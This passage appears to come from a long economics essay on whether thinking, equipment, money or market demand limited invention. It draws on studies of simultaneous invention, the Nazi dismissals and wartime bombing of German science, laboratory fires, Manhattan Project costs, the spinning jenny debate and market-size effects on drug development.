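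In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2011) looked at the most famous inventions and found rival inventors for almost all of them. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce devised the integrated circuit independently within a few months of each other, and Noyce believed that existing knowledge and new materials would soon have led someone else to it. The exceptions were mostly accidents, such as penicillin. Lemley's main example of a deliberate invention without a rival is Chester Carlson's photocopier.

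His explanations for these coincidences include new materials, sudden changes in demand and wider access to the same knowledge. The telegraph is a good example of the first. Inventors proposed or built electric telegraphs from 1804 onwards, soon after the first batteries, but the signal was too weak to travel far. Once Joseph Henry had made powerful electromagnets, Samuel Morse and several Europeans produced working systems at nearly the same time.

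The cotton gin, which pulls cotton fibres off their seeds, appears on lists of late inventions and on lists of simultaneous ones. Crawford considers it late because Eli Whitney's machine of the 1790s was only a wooden box with wire teeth and mesh. But Lemley reports that other American mechanics were making toothed gins within a year or so. If only thinking had been missing, it would be odd for several people to come up with the gin at once after such a long wait. A sudden rise in demand would explain both the wait and the timing, and British cotton mills were expanding rapidly at the time.

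Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, was more systematic, checking about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For 105, at least one other person had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one or succeeded. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one person succeeded or came close. The rate hardly varied by type of invention.

In the other 33 cases, more than one person had the idea, but not all of them succeeded. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs, but almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Brian Potter concludes that the ideas behind important inventions are often fairly obvious.

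### Whether the inventions were the same, and independent

These counts depend on what qualifies as the same invention. *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), a post on the patent law blog IPBiz, objects that Lemley treats simultaneous inventions as interchangeable when they often weren't. Lemley argues that Thomas Edison merely found a better filament for a light bulb that others had already invented. Crawford credits Edison's laboratory with the invention, because earlier bulbs burned out too quickly or cost too much. By Crawford's definition, some of the simultaneous inventors had only a prototype, so the invention no longer counts as simultaneous.

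John Howells and Ron Katznelson go further in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), arguing that Lemley got his facts wrong on Edison, Watt, the Wright brothers and others. Lemley rejected the criticism. Potter used stricter categories, but he too had to make judgements, for example about whether Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or only a description.

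Inventors may also have influenced one another. Thomas Hancock began working on vulcanised rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied engineers from competing firms developing mobile phone standards. Firms that received the same technical documents were more likely to file similar patents afterwards. The likelihood rose by up to about five times if their engineers had also met in person. Some simultaneous inventions that look inevitable may therefore be partly the result of people reading the same papers and talking to one another.

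Researchers who are cut off from each other, by contrast, can miss each other's discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research by the economist Matt Clancy, describes how American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War. When contact resumed, Soviet work helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Mathematics needs very little equipment, so a lack of materials can't explain why Americans had missed these results. This is some of the better evidence that an idea can be within reach for decades without anyone finding it.

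### How often chance alone would produce coincidences

Simultaneous discovery seems to be rare in ordinary research. Clancy estimates from a 1966 survey of academics that rivals beat researchers to the result in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked out 2.9% of protein structures. Formal disputes over who invented something first involved only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications. Important problems attract more people, which probably explains much of the difference from Potter's 38%.

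Even a high rate of coincidence doesn't prove that ingredients were scarce. Suppose the materials for many inventions have long been available, all the inventions are equally easy to find, and people find them independently and at random. If an average of m people find each one, the usual formula for chance events (the Poisson distribution) implies that a share e^(−m) of the inventions have no inventor and a share m × e^(−m) have exactly one.

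| Average number of inventors per idea (m) | Share of ideas that somebody finds | Share of those with two or more inventors | Extra ideas found with 10% more inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 38% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 1.4% |

The middle row reproduces Potter's 38%, even though the calculation assumes that only thinking is scarce. In that row, 41% of the ideas remain unfound, and 10% more inventors would find nearly 6% more ideas. Extra inventors would add little only if almost every invention had several inventors, as Lemley believes. The exact figures deserve little weight because real ideas differ greatly in how easy they are to find. But they show why the date of a new ingredient is better evidence of what was scarce than the number of inventors. If several inventors succeeded soon after electromagnets improved, that is evidence that good electromagnets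 had been scarce, but the same number of successes scattered over a century could be luck.

Small populations can produce the reverse pattern, in which an invention is made once and then spreads. The Conversation's *How a handful of prehistoric geniuses launched humanity's technological revolution* argues that the bow, though useful, seems to have had a single origin. If that is right, the bow was limited by the idea rather than the materials, since wood and string were available almost everywhere.

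These examples can't show which limit was more common, because writers choose late inventions that look simple in hindsight, and famous inventions had unusually many people working on them. Ideas that people could have had but still haven't are missing from every list. Crawford suggests fitting a statistical model to many inventions to identify those that were measurably late. For now, timing is most informative about individual inventions with detailed records, such as Watt's engine, where we know when the idea, the boring machine and the money each arrived.

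## Scientists compared with laboratories, equipment and money

In Germany and Austria, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from 1933 onwards, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) treats the two events as natural experiments, which make it possible to compare how much research suffers from losing scientists and from losing laboratories.

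### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Waldinger (2012), a full draft of the paper, describes a sample of 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at 35 universities. Waldinger recorded who worked in each department at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and counted the papers they published in leading journals over the five years around each date. He then compared changes in output between departments that lost many people and those that lost few, and between departments with more and less bomb damage.

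By 1940 the government had dismissed about 15% of the physicists, 14% of the chemists and 19% of the mathematicians. The losses varied widely between universities and subjects. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians, while Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. Bomb damage also varied widely, and within a city it was close to random, because even late in the war bombers could not aim at a particular physics department. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination.

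Waldinger found that losing 10% of its scientists, or about one person in a typical department, lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to about the 48th. The bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but the departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

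The short-run gap may be smaller than these figures imply. A university could move its chemists into an undamaged physics building, so damage to one department's rooms doesn't fully measure the loss of space. When Waldinger instead used average damage across all of a university's science departments, the effect of a 10% loss roughly doubled, to 0.11. When he corrected for errors in the damage records, it was 0.13 in 1950 and still 0.11 in 1961. By those estimates, losing scientists was about twice, rather than four times, as harmful as losing the same percentage of buildings. By 1970 the bombed departments had recovered in every version of the analysis.

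Bombing seems to have hurt mathematicians' work as much as chemists', although mathematicians need far less equipment. The sample for each subject is small, so this could be chance. It could also mean that the figures partly reflect lost libraries and general disruption, which would make the bombing a poor test of how much laboratory equipment matters.

### Why the loss of scientists lasted

The dismissed scientists were better than average. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of all the physicists, but their papers earned 64% of the citations to the field's recent work. In the 2012 draft, losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist.

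Star scientists mattered largely because they attracted other good scientists. The mathematician David Hilbert helped to bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born then helped to hire another physicist, James Franck. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Born, who later won a Nobel prize, and Franck, who already had one. Departments that lost scientists in the dismissals had returned to their expected size by 1980, but they had hired less productive people than they otherwise would have. Colleagues who stayed after 1933 did not become less productive, so the damage came mainly through recruitment.

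Waldinger estimates that the affected departments published about 9,600 fewer papers in leading journals because of the dismissals, a third of their output up to 1980. Departments that were bombed published about 1,000 fewer papers because of the bombing, or 6%. The loss to science as a whole must have been smaller, because most of the dismissed scientists found university posts abroad, and a talented young physicist who avoided Göttingen in the 1950s could still do good work in Munich.

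The comparison is also uneven because governments and universities rebuilt what the bombs had destroyed, while few of the exiled scientists returned. Buildings may have mattered less in the long run only because they were replaced. Waldinger acknowledges this. In a summary for the London School of Economics, *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), he adds that science has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. Physics departments in the 1930s therefore had much less equipment to lose than departments do today.

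Early figures from Ukraine resemble the German pattern. In *War and Science in Ukraine* (2023), Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. The war had damaged buildings at 22 of the top 100 universities, but they attribute most of the decline to the loss of scientists and of international collaboration. This is weak evidence about lasting effects, because it covers only a year and papers take a long time to publish. They also mention that many Soviet researchers left science after 1991 because pay was low and laboratories lacked materials, so a shortage of money can also reduce the number of scientists.

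### Equipment that scientists make themselves

Fires, floods and other events that damaged modern laboratories provide a newer test. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 such events from 1980 to 2012, including vandalism and technical failures. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists or that scientists seemed to have caused through carelessness. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist at another institution who had a similar field, career stage and publication record.

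After the event, the affected scientists published about 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, and they had not caught up 15 years later. Their output of the most cited papers fell by more. Scientists in the same department whose own laboratories were undamaged had no measurable drop in output, and neither did those with less than $100,000 of damage.

Stress or discouragement doesn't seem to explain the decline. In most sciences, a paper's first author did most of the work and its last author runs the laboratory. The affected scientists published as many first-author papers as before but fewer last-author papers, as one would expect if they had less equipment and material to offer.

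The lasting damage came from losing specialised research capital, such as instruments, animals or samples that the scientists had developed for their own research. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 caused an estimated $4 million of damage, but for one scientist the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Laboratory heads who lost specialised capital produced about 24% less afterwards, when papers in influential journals are given more weight. For those who lost only generic capital, such as microscopes and incubators that a supplier could replace, the average decline was about 6%, too small to distinguish from zero.

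Among scientists who lost only off-the-shelf equipment, those in the oldest third of laboratories even became more productive, presumably because insurers or universities replaced old machines with new ones. This suggests that outdated equipment had been holding them back. Lack of money plausibly explains why they had not replaced it earlier.

Losses of specialised equipment weren't random, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler accept that other differences between laboratories could explain part of the pattern. For instance, laboratories with greater damage were somewhat more likely to have lost equipment they had built themselves. But the scientists' accounts of what they could and couldn't replace fit Baruffaldi and Gaessler's explanation.

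*Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) found similar effects from a 1989 fire that killed about 400,000 mice at the Jackson Laboratory, which bred them for researchers across North America. The shortage affected how much scientists could do, and those who depended on the missing strains turned to topics that were new to them.

### Reconciling the two results

The studies agree that research can recover from the loss of equipment that money can replace, since bombed departments recovered and so did modern laboratories that lost only standard equipment. They seem to conflict over specialised equipment, but Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out that their study followed individual scientists, while Waldinger's followed departments. A chemist whose samples burned in 1944 might never have caught up, but the department could recover by hiring a younger chemist who worked on something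 else.

They had no data on a loss of scientists comparable to the fires, so they can't say whether people or equipment matter more today. Their results do show that money equal to a laboratory's value isn't always enough to replace it.

Specialised equipment also blurs the distinction between researchers' thinking and research capital. The genetic strains lost at Santa Cruz came partly from a scientist's decisions about what to breed and keep, so losing them meant losing some of the results of past thinking. But much of the 14 years probably went on handling the organisms and waiting for them to reproduce. Someone who thought ten times as fast would make better choices and might find a shortcut, but would still have to wait for each new generation.

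### What the émigré chemists added

Some of the scientists dismissed in Germany settled in the United States, which let researchers test whether their arrival led Americans to invent more. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared patenting by US inventors in the émigrés' fields of chemistry with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

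The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The researchers therefore also used the pre-1933 fields of all dismissed chemists, whether or not they later came to America. Nobody could have chosen those fields with the American market of the 1940s in mind, and the researchers still found a substantial increase.

The extra patents came mainly from Americans who were new to these fields, rather than from established inventors patenting more. A few people with rare knowledge apparently made it possible for others to enter. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that inventions become inevitable once the necessary resources and demand exist, since American chemists already had laboratories, materials and a large chemical industry to sell to.

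However, the newcomers may have given up work in other fields, in which case total invention rose by less than 31%. The émigré chemists also arrived in a country with a chemical industry and might have had much less effect without one, so their success is also consistent with people and research capital being complements.

### Money for a prototype

Sometimes a small firm has an idea and people who could develop it, but can't afford to test it. Howell (2017) studied this problem in *Financing Innovation*, using research grants that the US Department of Energy awards to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Firms just above and below the cut-off should be similar, so a difference in their later success is probably due to the grant. The data cover applications from 1995 to 2013, according to a report for the Department of Energy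 (2019).

A first-stage grant, typically $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In an earlier draft, Howell (2014) estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. Winners also obtained more patents and earned more revenue, and the effects were stronger for firms that had more trouble raising money.

Howell concludes that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors whether the technology worked. In these cases the idea already existed, but the firm lacked the means to test it. She found little support for the alternative explanation that investors took the award itself as a sign of quality.

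Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the larger second-stage grants had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by later citations. Nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and the more promising firms seem to have been less likely to apply. The weak result may therefore reflect which firms applied as much as the effect of the money.

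The grants don't separate the effect of thinking from that of equipment, because a firm can spend $150,000 on an engineer's salary or on parts. A doubling of venture capital for the winners also doesn't mean that innovation doubled overall, because some investors may have backed a winner instead of a firm ranked just below it, which would appear as a gain in Howell's comparison. Still, the results are good evidence that lack of money stops some workable ideas when someone has to build the first version.

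### What research budgets pay for

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the American and OECD figures that Jones uses, and this share includes several kinds of pay. NCSES, the US government's statistical centre for science and engineering, gives a more detailed breakdown for American companies in *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. The breakdown covers $692 billion of research that companies carried out in 2022.

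| Type of cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 369.9 | 53% |
| Pay in company stock | 71.7 | 10% |
| Temporary staff | 31.0 | 4% |
| Materials and supplies | 45.6 | 7% |
| Depreciation of buildings and equipment | 22.6 | 3% |
| Equipment charged in the year of purchase | 10.9 | 2% |
| Leases and rent | 10.9 | 2% |
| Licences and other purchased services | 27.0 | 4% |
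| Other | 101.9 | 15% |

The first three rows add up to 68%. Equipment, buildings and materials account for only about 13%, although some of the large "other" category may belong with them. Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lasting machine over its useful life, so it can understate current purchases. But a companion NCSES table shows that the difference is small here. Replacing depreciation with the $36 billion that firms spent on research buildings and equipment raises the total by 2% and lowers the labour share by about one percentage point.

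The labour share overstates how much firms spend on thinking, because wages also pay for hands-on work and for the time scientists spend ordering supplies and attending meetings. The 10% that employees received in stock also depends on the company's share price, which can double even if employees do no more thinking than before.

Some research capital is also counted as wages. When scientists spend six years building an instrument, the accounts record their salaries rather than a new machine. Baruffaldi and Gaessler note that official statistics don't count the costs of such self-made capital as capital, even though its scientific value can far exceed any market price.

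Spending on labour also leaves out some thinking, because the prices of licences, purchased services and sophisticated microscopes partly pay for thinking done at other companies. But the adjustment for hands-on work is probably larger. If half of research labour went on tasks other than thinking, thinking would account for about a third of spending instead of two-thirds. Nobody seems to have measured how much labour goes on thinking across all research, although it matters a great deal for how much cheap thinking could accelerate progress.

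### The Manhattan Project

Averages also hide projects in which laboratories and designers account for a small part of the cost. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson give its costs up to the end of 1945 in *The New World* (1962), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

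| Part of the project | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly plants to enrich uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, reactors and plants to make plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

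The Manhattan Project spent 84% of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and 8% on Los Alamos and other research. Physicists had worked out by 1941 that a bomb was probably feasible, but it needed kilograms of one of these materials, and almost none of either existed. More bomb designers at Los Alamos could not have made up for the shortage.

The 8% understates the role of thinking, because the cost of the plants includes the work of the engineers who designed them. Better knowledge could also have avoided a lot of construction. The project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, partly because nobody knew which would work in time. The two largest cost about $500 million each, so a reliable answer in 1942 might have been worth several times the budget of Los Alamos. But calculation alone could not have provided that answer,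 since engineers were still struggling to make a suitable barrier for gaseous diffusion, one of the three methods, after construction of the plant had begun.

The Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and roughly two-thirds of them were construction workers, so a high labour share would not have meant that the project consisted mostly of thinking.

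## Prices, wages and market demand

People usually develop a new machine or drug only if they expect it to earn back the cost of making it work, which depends on prices and sales. The atomic bomb was an exception because the American government wanted it badly enough to build plants for three enrichment methods at once.

Suppose a machine costs £500 to develop and saves each user £1 a year, and the inventor can collect a tenth of that saving. The inventor breaks even with 1,000 users over five years. If higher wages doubled the saving, 500 users would be enough. In a country with only 200 possible users, the machine wouldn't be worth developing at either wage over the same period, even if everyone in the trade had thought of it.

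### High wages and cheap coal

Induced innovation is invention aimed at using less of an input that has become expensive. The idea goes back to John Hicks in 1932, and the economic historian Robert Allen used it to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. British wages were high compared with the cost of machinery, and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with capital and fuel were profitable in Britain but not elsewhere. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) compares wages with the cost of using capital goods. The ratio was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages, but by the 18th century it was up to two and a half times higher in England.

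Coal mattered most for the steam engine. Newcomen's engines wasted fuel, and Britain had far more coal mines than France where they were worth running. In Allen's account, the engines stayed in use at the mines while engineers improved them, until they burned so little coal that they were profitable in countries where fuel was expensive.

The economist W. E. G. Salter argued against induced innovation in 1960. He said that a firm gains as much from saving £100 of coal as from saving £100 of wages, so high wages give it no special reason to look for labour-saving machines. But many machines replace one input with another, and whether that saves money depends on the prices of both. Allen's main example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the mid-1760s. It let one woman turn a row of spindles from a single wheel. A spinning wheel cost about a shilling and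 a jenny with 24 spindles about 70 shillings, so the jenny used about 70 times as much capital per worker.

### The return on a spinning jenny

Allen asked whether a woman who spun at home would gain by buying a jenny. He assumed that she spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled her speed, so she could make the same yarn in 33 days. The machine lasted ten years, and maintenance cost a tenth of its price each year.

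| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Price in days of spinning | 134 | 311 |
| Value of 67 days saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly maintenance | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Yearly rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

The rate of return is the interest rate r at which ten years of savings are worth exactly what the machine cost:

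price = net yearly saving × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)¹⁰]

Other investments at the time returned about 15%, so by this calculation the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. When Allen varied the hours worked and the gain in speed, the English return ranged from 12% to 59%, while the French return reached 15% only in the most favourable case. His figure for India, −5.2%, is largely conjecture because he had no Indian price for a jenny and no wage for Indian women. He estimated the price from general capital prices and assumed that women earned half a man's wage.

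Adoption of the jenny fits Allen's results. Britain reportedly had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. Ignorance can't explain that gap, because a French official had sent his son to Lancashire for a jenny in 1771 and the government had promoted the machine ever since. Allen concludes that there was no point in inventing the jenny in France, because the French barely used it even when they could copy it.

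Oddly, the spinner in Allen's calculation buys an expensive machine and uses it only 33 days a year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, assumed instead that she kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn. With Allen's other figures unchanged, the return jumped to 139% in England and 54% in France. They concluded that the jenny was profitable in both countries and that its absence from French cottages remains unexplained. They valued all the extra yarn at the old price, which is reasonable for the first spinners to buy a jenny but less so once thousands own one.

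Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepted that rising output was the more realistic assumption, but replied that the jenny was still unprofitable in France once the other steps of making yarn are counted. Workers had to clean the cotton and card it, combing the fibres into a loose strand, before spinning it. By his figures, a pound of yarn took one day of spinning and 1.07 days of other work. Tripling the speed of spinning cuts the total from 2.07 days to 1.40, so a woman who did every step herself would make only 48% more yarn. If her 100 days covered all the steps, the return on a jenny would be roughly 22% in England, and in France the jenny would never pay for itself.

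Spinning and carding were complements, like the thinking and experiments in the twelve-month project described earlier. The French result therefore depends on who did the carding. A spinner who could buy ready-carded cotton at a fair price would have gained far more from a jenny than one who had to card the cotton first. Neither side's figures show how many French spinners could do this.

Even if Allen is right about France, his figures make the timing of the invention in England hard to explain by profit alone. He doubts that the jenny cost more than £500 to develop. At a required return of 15% a year, about 145 jennies would have saved their users enough to cover that sum, and there were 20,000 within a generation. Allen dates the sharp rise in the profitability of spinning machinery to the late 17th century, so the potential gain was large for more than half a century before the jenny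 was invented.

People did try to profit from mechanizing spinning. One historian found signs of spinning machines in Norwich early in the 18th century, and in the 1740s John Wyatt and Lewis Paul reportedly spent at least £50,000 on an unsuccessful attempt to spin with rollers. Demand gave them a reason to try, but they still had to make the machine work. The money a machine saved its users also did not automatically go to its inventor. Mobs destroyed Hargreaves's jennies, and his lawyer advised him that his patent would fail in court because he had already sold some machines.

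### Whether spinners were expensive

Allen's argument depends on English spinning having been costly. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider tested this with about 2,550 observations of spinners' wages from the late 16th to the early 19th century, taken from account books, workhouse records and other sources. A typical spinner in these records produced about 2.5 pounds of yarn a week, well below the pound a day that historians had often assumed a woman could spin. Most earned 3 or 4 pence a day, whereas Allen's series put full-time earnings at 8 pence around 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s. Wages rose by only about 0.3% a year.

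Allen agrees that spinners earned very little. He argues that most worked part-time, and says he had always assumed typical earnings of 40% of the full-time wage, or 3.2 pence a day, which fits the new data after 1730. He also objects that many of the records come from spinning schools and charities, whose workers were beginners or too unproductive to support themselves. In their reply, *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider grant that some women spun part-time but doubt that poor women chose to leave their wheels idle. They argue that spinners more often worked long days when they had fibre and did other jobs when they didn't. They also point out that Allen had dropped, without saying so, the 12-pence peak that had coincided with the great spinning inventions.

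The dispute over how fast hand spinners worked, and for how many days a year, makes little difference to how much money a jenny would save. *The Spinning Jenny* (Allen 2011) describes a spinner who makes 100 pounds of yarn in 100 days. A woman who makes 2.5 pounds a week and works 250 days a year makes 104 pounds. Merchants paid by the pound, so a jenny that tripled either woman's speed would save about the same amount at a given rate per pound. By Allen's original formula, the jenny returned at least 15% wherever hand spinning cost more than about 3.8 pence a pound.

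Most of the piece rates that Humphries and Schneider first collected were between 3 and 8 pence a pound, mainly for wool. For cotton, Allen cites a history published in 1823 that puts the cost at 9 pence in 1760, though nobody knows where its author got the figure. The jenny was therefore probably profitable for English cotton spinners even if they were poor. But its profitability can't explain why it was invented when it was. After adding more than 1,700 observations, Humphries and Schneider found no upward trend in piece rates and no jump around 1760, though they accept that cotton yarn was sometimes hard to get in some regions.

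They also suggest that the jenny may have appealed to manufacturers because it made cheap child labour more productive. Early jennies were awkward for adults, who had to bend over to work them, and an 18th-century observer was surprised at how well children of nine to twelve managed them. Prices would still have guided the invention, but low wages would have been part of the attraction.

### Craftsmen who could build the machines

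Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the supply of inventions than on the demand for them. He argues that Britain led because of its useful knowledge, meaning knowledge of nature and techniques, and because that knowledge reached people who could apply it. Scientists, manufacturers and inventors exchanged it through books, societies and lectures, in a movement he calls the Industrial Enlightenment. In *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr (2021) also attributes Britain's lead to the engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights who turned inventors' designs into working machines. He credits the British apprenticeship system with training them.

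Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, is a poor example of the Enlightenment part of Mokyr's theory. He was an illiterate weaver, and a small farmer and cloth merchant paid for his experiments. Allen concedes that one man doesn't refute the theory and that England also had upper-class inventors of the kind Mokyr describes. Mokyr and his co-authors concede in turn that the jenny was a simple wooden machine that a decent local carpenter could build.

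Later machines were harder to make. Arkwright's water frame had metal rollers, spindles and gears that had to mesh precisely, and cotton firms advertised for clockmakers and toolmakers. In 1799 an insurer valued the "clockmaker's work" in one textile mill at £950 out of £2,950. French inventors had built important machine tools decades before their British rivals, including a lathe with a slide rest around 1750, but nobody in France developed them further. France seems to have had the ideas but too few people who could make and improve the machines.

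Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared these explanations across the counties of England. The textile industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful, whereas it should have grown most where labour was expensive if high wages drove mechanisation. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little of the difference between counties.

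In the 2020 version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues measured the share of men in each of 41 counties who worked in textiles in 1831. To estimate earlier skills, they counted the mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census by county of birth, since most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. Skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together accounted for 70% of the differences in textile share between counties. The elasticity was about 2 for skills and −6 for wages. Taken at face value, these elasticities mean that a county with 10% more skilled men had a textile share about 21% higher, and one with 10% higher wages had a share about 44% lower.

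New machines might have created the skills. Economists writing on VoxEU estimate that raising a county from no steam engines to the level of the West Riding of Yorkshire would have cut its share of unskilled workers by 13 percentage points. To address this possibility, Kelly and colleagues predicted later skills from the price of a watchmaker's apprenticeship in the mid-18th century, before most textile machines existed. An apprenticeship should have been cheaper where many masters could teach the trade. Using these predicted skills hardly changed their results.

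The test is strong evidence about where factories grew but weaker evidence about why anyone invented the machines, because an inventor could respond to high wages across England while manufacturers put their mills in the counties where wages were lowest. Kelly and colleagues warn against concluding that low wages and high skills caused the Industrial Revolution. They also give coal an important role, because it provided metalworkers with cheap heat for centuries, which helped build up their skills.

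Skilled craftsmen are hard to place in the dispute over whether thinking limited technological progress. Filing a gear until it runs smoothly involves solving a problem, but it also takes trained hands and years of practice. If such craftsmen were scarce, faster reasoning alone would have removed only part of the limit.

### Patents that followed investment

The best-known case for demand as a general cause of invention is *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) by the American economist Jacob Schmookler. He sorted US patents by the industry that would use the invention, so a patent for a better locomotive brake counted under railways even if a steel company owned it. He then compared the patents with each industry's investment in new equipment.

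Schmookler found that railway patents rose and fell with investment over many decades. Investment usually changed direction first, which is evidence against the explanation that new inventions caused the investment. Across some 20 industries around 1940, the number of patents on equipment was almost proportional to investment. Schmookler also studied the histories of more than 900 important inventions in farming, railways, petroleum refining and papermaking. For most of them, he found no record of what had prompted the inventor. For the rest, the prompt was nearly always a costly problem or a chance to make money, and he found no case in which it was clearly a scientific discovery.

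Schmookler's figures have another possible explanation. An industry that buys a lot of equipment also employs many engineers and mechanics who use it every day and notice its faults. More investment may therefore mean more people thinking about a problem as well as more customers for a solution. F. M. Scherer repeated the comparison in 1982 with a much larger set of industries. He confirmed the link for equipment, though it was weaker than in Schmookler's data, and found an even weaker link for materials.

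David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg made a broader attack in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). Several surveys of individual innovations had seemed to show that demand mattered most. In one, Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis studied 567 innovations in five industries and traced about three-quarters to a market or production need, and only about a fifth to a new technical opportunity. Mowery and Rosenberg objected that these surveys confused need with demand, which is the amount people will buy at a given price. People and firms need countless things, including repairs to their own machines, so one can find a need behind almost any invention after the fact. Most of the surveys also covered only innovations that firms had brought into use, which left out most products with no customers.

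To show that demand caused an invention, one would have to show that demand changed and the invention followed. Rosenberg had already pointed out in 1974 that some demands go unmet for centuries. Sick people would always have paid for a cure for infections, but no one could make one before biologists understood bacteria. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that an invention needs both a market and a technical possibility, and that the surveys hadn't shown the market to be more important.

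### Drugs for an ageing population

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the American baby boom to study a change in demand that drug companies could not have caused. As the baby boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs that mainly young people take and grew for drugs that people take in middle age. They divided drugs into 33 categories and estimated the potential market for each from the number of Americans of each age and how much people of that age spent on it. They then counted the new drugs that regulators approved between 1970 and 2000.

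A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4% to 6%. Births in the 1950s affected the later market for heart drugs but were not a response to demand for those drugs, so this evidence comes much closer to meeting Mowery and Rosenberg's standard than Schmookler's figures do.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015) used newer sales data and estimated that a 1% larger market brings only 0.23% more new drugs, or one extra drug for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. The two studies measure markets differently, but the gap between this figure and the earlier estimate of 4% is too wide to use either as a general rule.

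Amy Finkelstein (2004) found that when American policies raised the expected sales of certain vaccines, the number of clinical trials for new vaccines against the same diseases rose about two and a half times. She found no comparable rise in earlier stages of research. Companies seem to have paid to test candidates they already had, which suggests that the lack of a market, rather than a lack of ideas, had been holding back their development.

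### Indian cotton in the American Civil War

Sudden changes in supply can also redirect invention. Before the American Civil War, the United States supplied more than three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton. The Union's blockade of southern ports cut off most of it, and in 1862 Britain imported less than half as much cotton as in 1860. Most of what arrived came from India. Indian cotton was dirtier, with shorter fibres and seeds that were harder to remove, so machines designed for American cotton handled it badly.

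In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), W. Walker Hanlon used British patents to study how inventors reacted. Patents surged for the machines that mattered most for Indian cotton, which were gins for removing seeds and machines for cleaning and carding the fibres. Other textile technologies showed no similar surge. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton later returned to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton was still relatively more plentiful than before, as one would expect if better machines had made it more useful.

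When American cotton became scarce, inventors mainly improved the use of its substitute. The simplest version of induced innovation predicts that they would have looked for ways to use less American cotton, but Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change allows for what they did. In that theory, if two inputs can easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution above 1), invention tends to favour the more plentiful one, because machines that use it have a larger market. Invention tends to favour the scarcer input if the two are complements.

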